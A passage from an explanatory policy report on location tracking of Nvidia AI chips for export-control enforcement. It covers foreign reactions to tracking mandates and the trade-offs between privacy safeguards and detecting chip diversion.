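Kellerman regards tracking and remote disabling as a transfer of power to the United States. He compares this concern to European fears about the F-35, an American fighter jet that has no kill switch but depends on software updates and intelligence that the United States controls. AI chips are similar, because their owners depend on Nvidia for drivers, repairs and future products. The United States could therefore pressure owners even if their chips never reported a location.

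European governments want to reduce this dependence but have few immediate alternatives. The EU aims to raise its share of the world's chip production from 10% to 20% by 2030, but Kellerman cites an estimate that the share will reach 11.7%.

In Southeast Asia the complaint is likely to be about unequal treatment. Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, so a Malaysian company in Johor must report while an American cloud company in the next building need not. Nvidia also weakened its distinction between hardware controls and optional software by making the software compulsory, although a neocloud can still refuse at the risk of losing Nvidia as a supplier.

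Malaysia has an economic interest in how AI chips are tracked. According to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), S&P Global found that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of Johor's data-centre capacity. Records that link chips to their users could give Washington grounds to restrict a large part of this leasing, much of which may be legal.

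Gulf buyers have so far accepted supervision in return for chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met its security and reporting requirements. Large buyers will accept such conditions when the alternative is no Nvidia chips, but they might not if Huawei could offer something comparable.

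The main published argument that mandates drive buyers to China comes from industry supporters. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, which they advertised as "ITAR-free", a reference to the American regulations. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

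The Huawei figures are weak evidence about tracking because they cover only China, where American rules exclude Nvidia's best chips and Beijing favours domestic ones. The satellite case is more relevant, but the export rules there put a licensing burden on the whole product, which is much heavier than a periodic location check. The H20 dispute is the most direct evidence, since Chinese officials cited tracking when they discouraged purchases, but China also had its own suppliers to promote. A Saudi company that chose Huawei to avoid American oversight would also have to consider what Beijing might learn or control.

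### Safeguards and what they cost

Several safeguards would reduce these risks, and most of them make diversion somewhat harder to detect.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Record only whether a chip is outside forbidden countries | Knowledge of exact sites | Misses moves within a country |
| Delete raw timings after a fixed period | Histories of uptime and movement | Less evidence for cases that surface late |
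| Use landmarks run by different operators | One government's control of the result | More operators to vet, and more servers |
| Publish the code | Hidden data collection | Evaders can study it |
| Restrict use of the data by law | Commercial or diplomatic abuse | Officials cannot pursue other offences with it |
| Leave out any way to send commands | Remote shut-off | A diverted chip keeps running |

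Recording only a chip's coarse location does little to weaken enforcement if the rule is just that chips must stay out of China. It weakens enforcement more if the rule depends on who holds the chips, because an unreported move from Johor to a Chinese tenant's building in Kuala Lumpur would pass every check. Coarse records would also hide sudden changes in a chip's usual response delay, which can show that someone has moved it.

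Deletion has a similar drawback. In September 2026, C4ADS identified shipments made between 2023 and 2025, and a 90-day limit would have erased any timings from those years. A reasonable compromise would be to delete raw timings after 90 days, keep the date and result of each check for the five-year limitation period, and preserve the whole file for any chip under investigation.

Having independent operators run the landmarks need not make checks less reliable. Suppose that Nvidia, BIS and the host country's telecoms regulator each ran one landmark, and that each failed to get a quick reply from an honest chip 5% of the time, independently of the others. If a chip needed quick replies to two of the three, an honest one would fail only about 0.7% of checks, and no single operator could pass or fail a chip. The host government would also see the results directly, which should make them easier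 to accept. But three parties would then hold the data, and near a border there may not be three good places for a landmark.

Publishing the code does little to weaken a timed check, which relies on a secret key and the speed of light, not a secret method. Fingerprinting is an exception because Tee and Happel want to hold some programs in reserve. Nvidia has published its agent's code, and owners can write sample output to their own disks to see what it would send. They can't inspect the GPU firmware this way.

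Legal limits on the records matter most where the data would be useful for other purposes. BIS has already threatened trade measures against governments that tolerate evasion, and an inventory of a country's AI chips would help American officials in any trade negotiation. A law could restrict use of the records to diversion cases and let owners see and correct their entries. Foreign owners would struggle to find out whether American officials had complied, so an outside auditor should be able to review who searched the records and why.

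The strictest privacy arrangement would leave the records with companies and give BIS only the failures. A company could then hide failures to avoid losing a customer. BIS could catch this by repeating the check on 299 randomly chosen chips that had passed. If 1% of the passes were false, BIS would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass, as long as the repeat check did not go through the same company.
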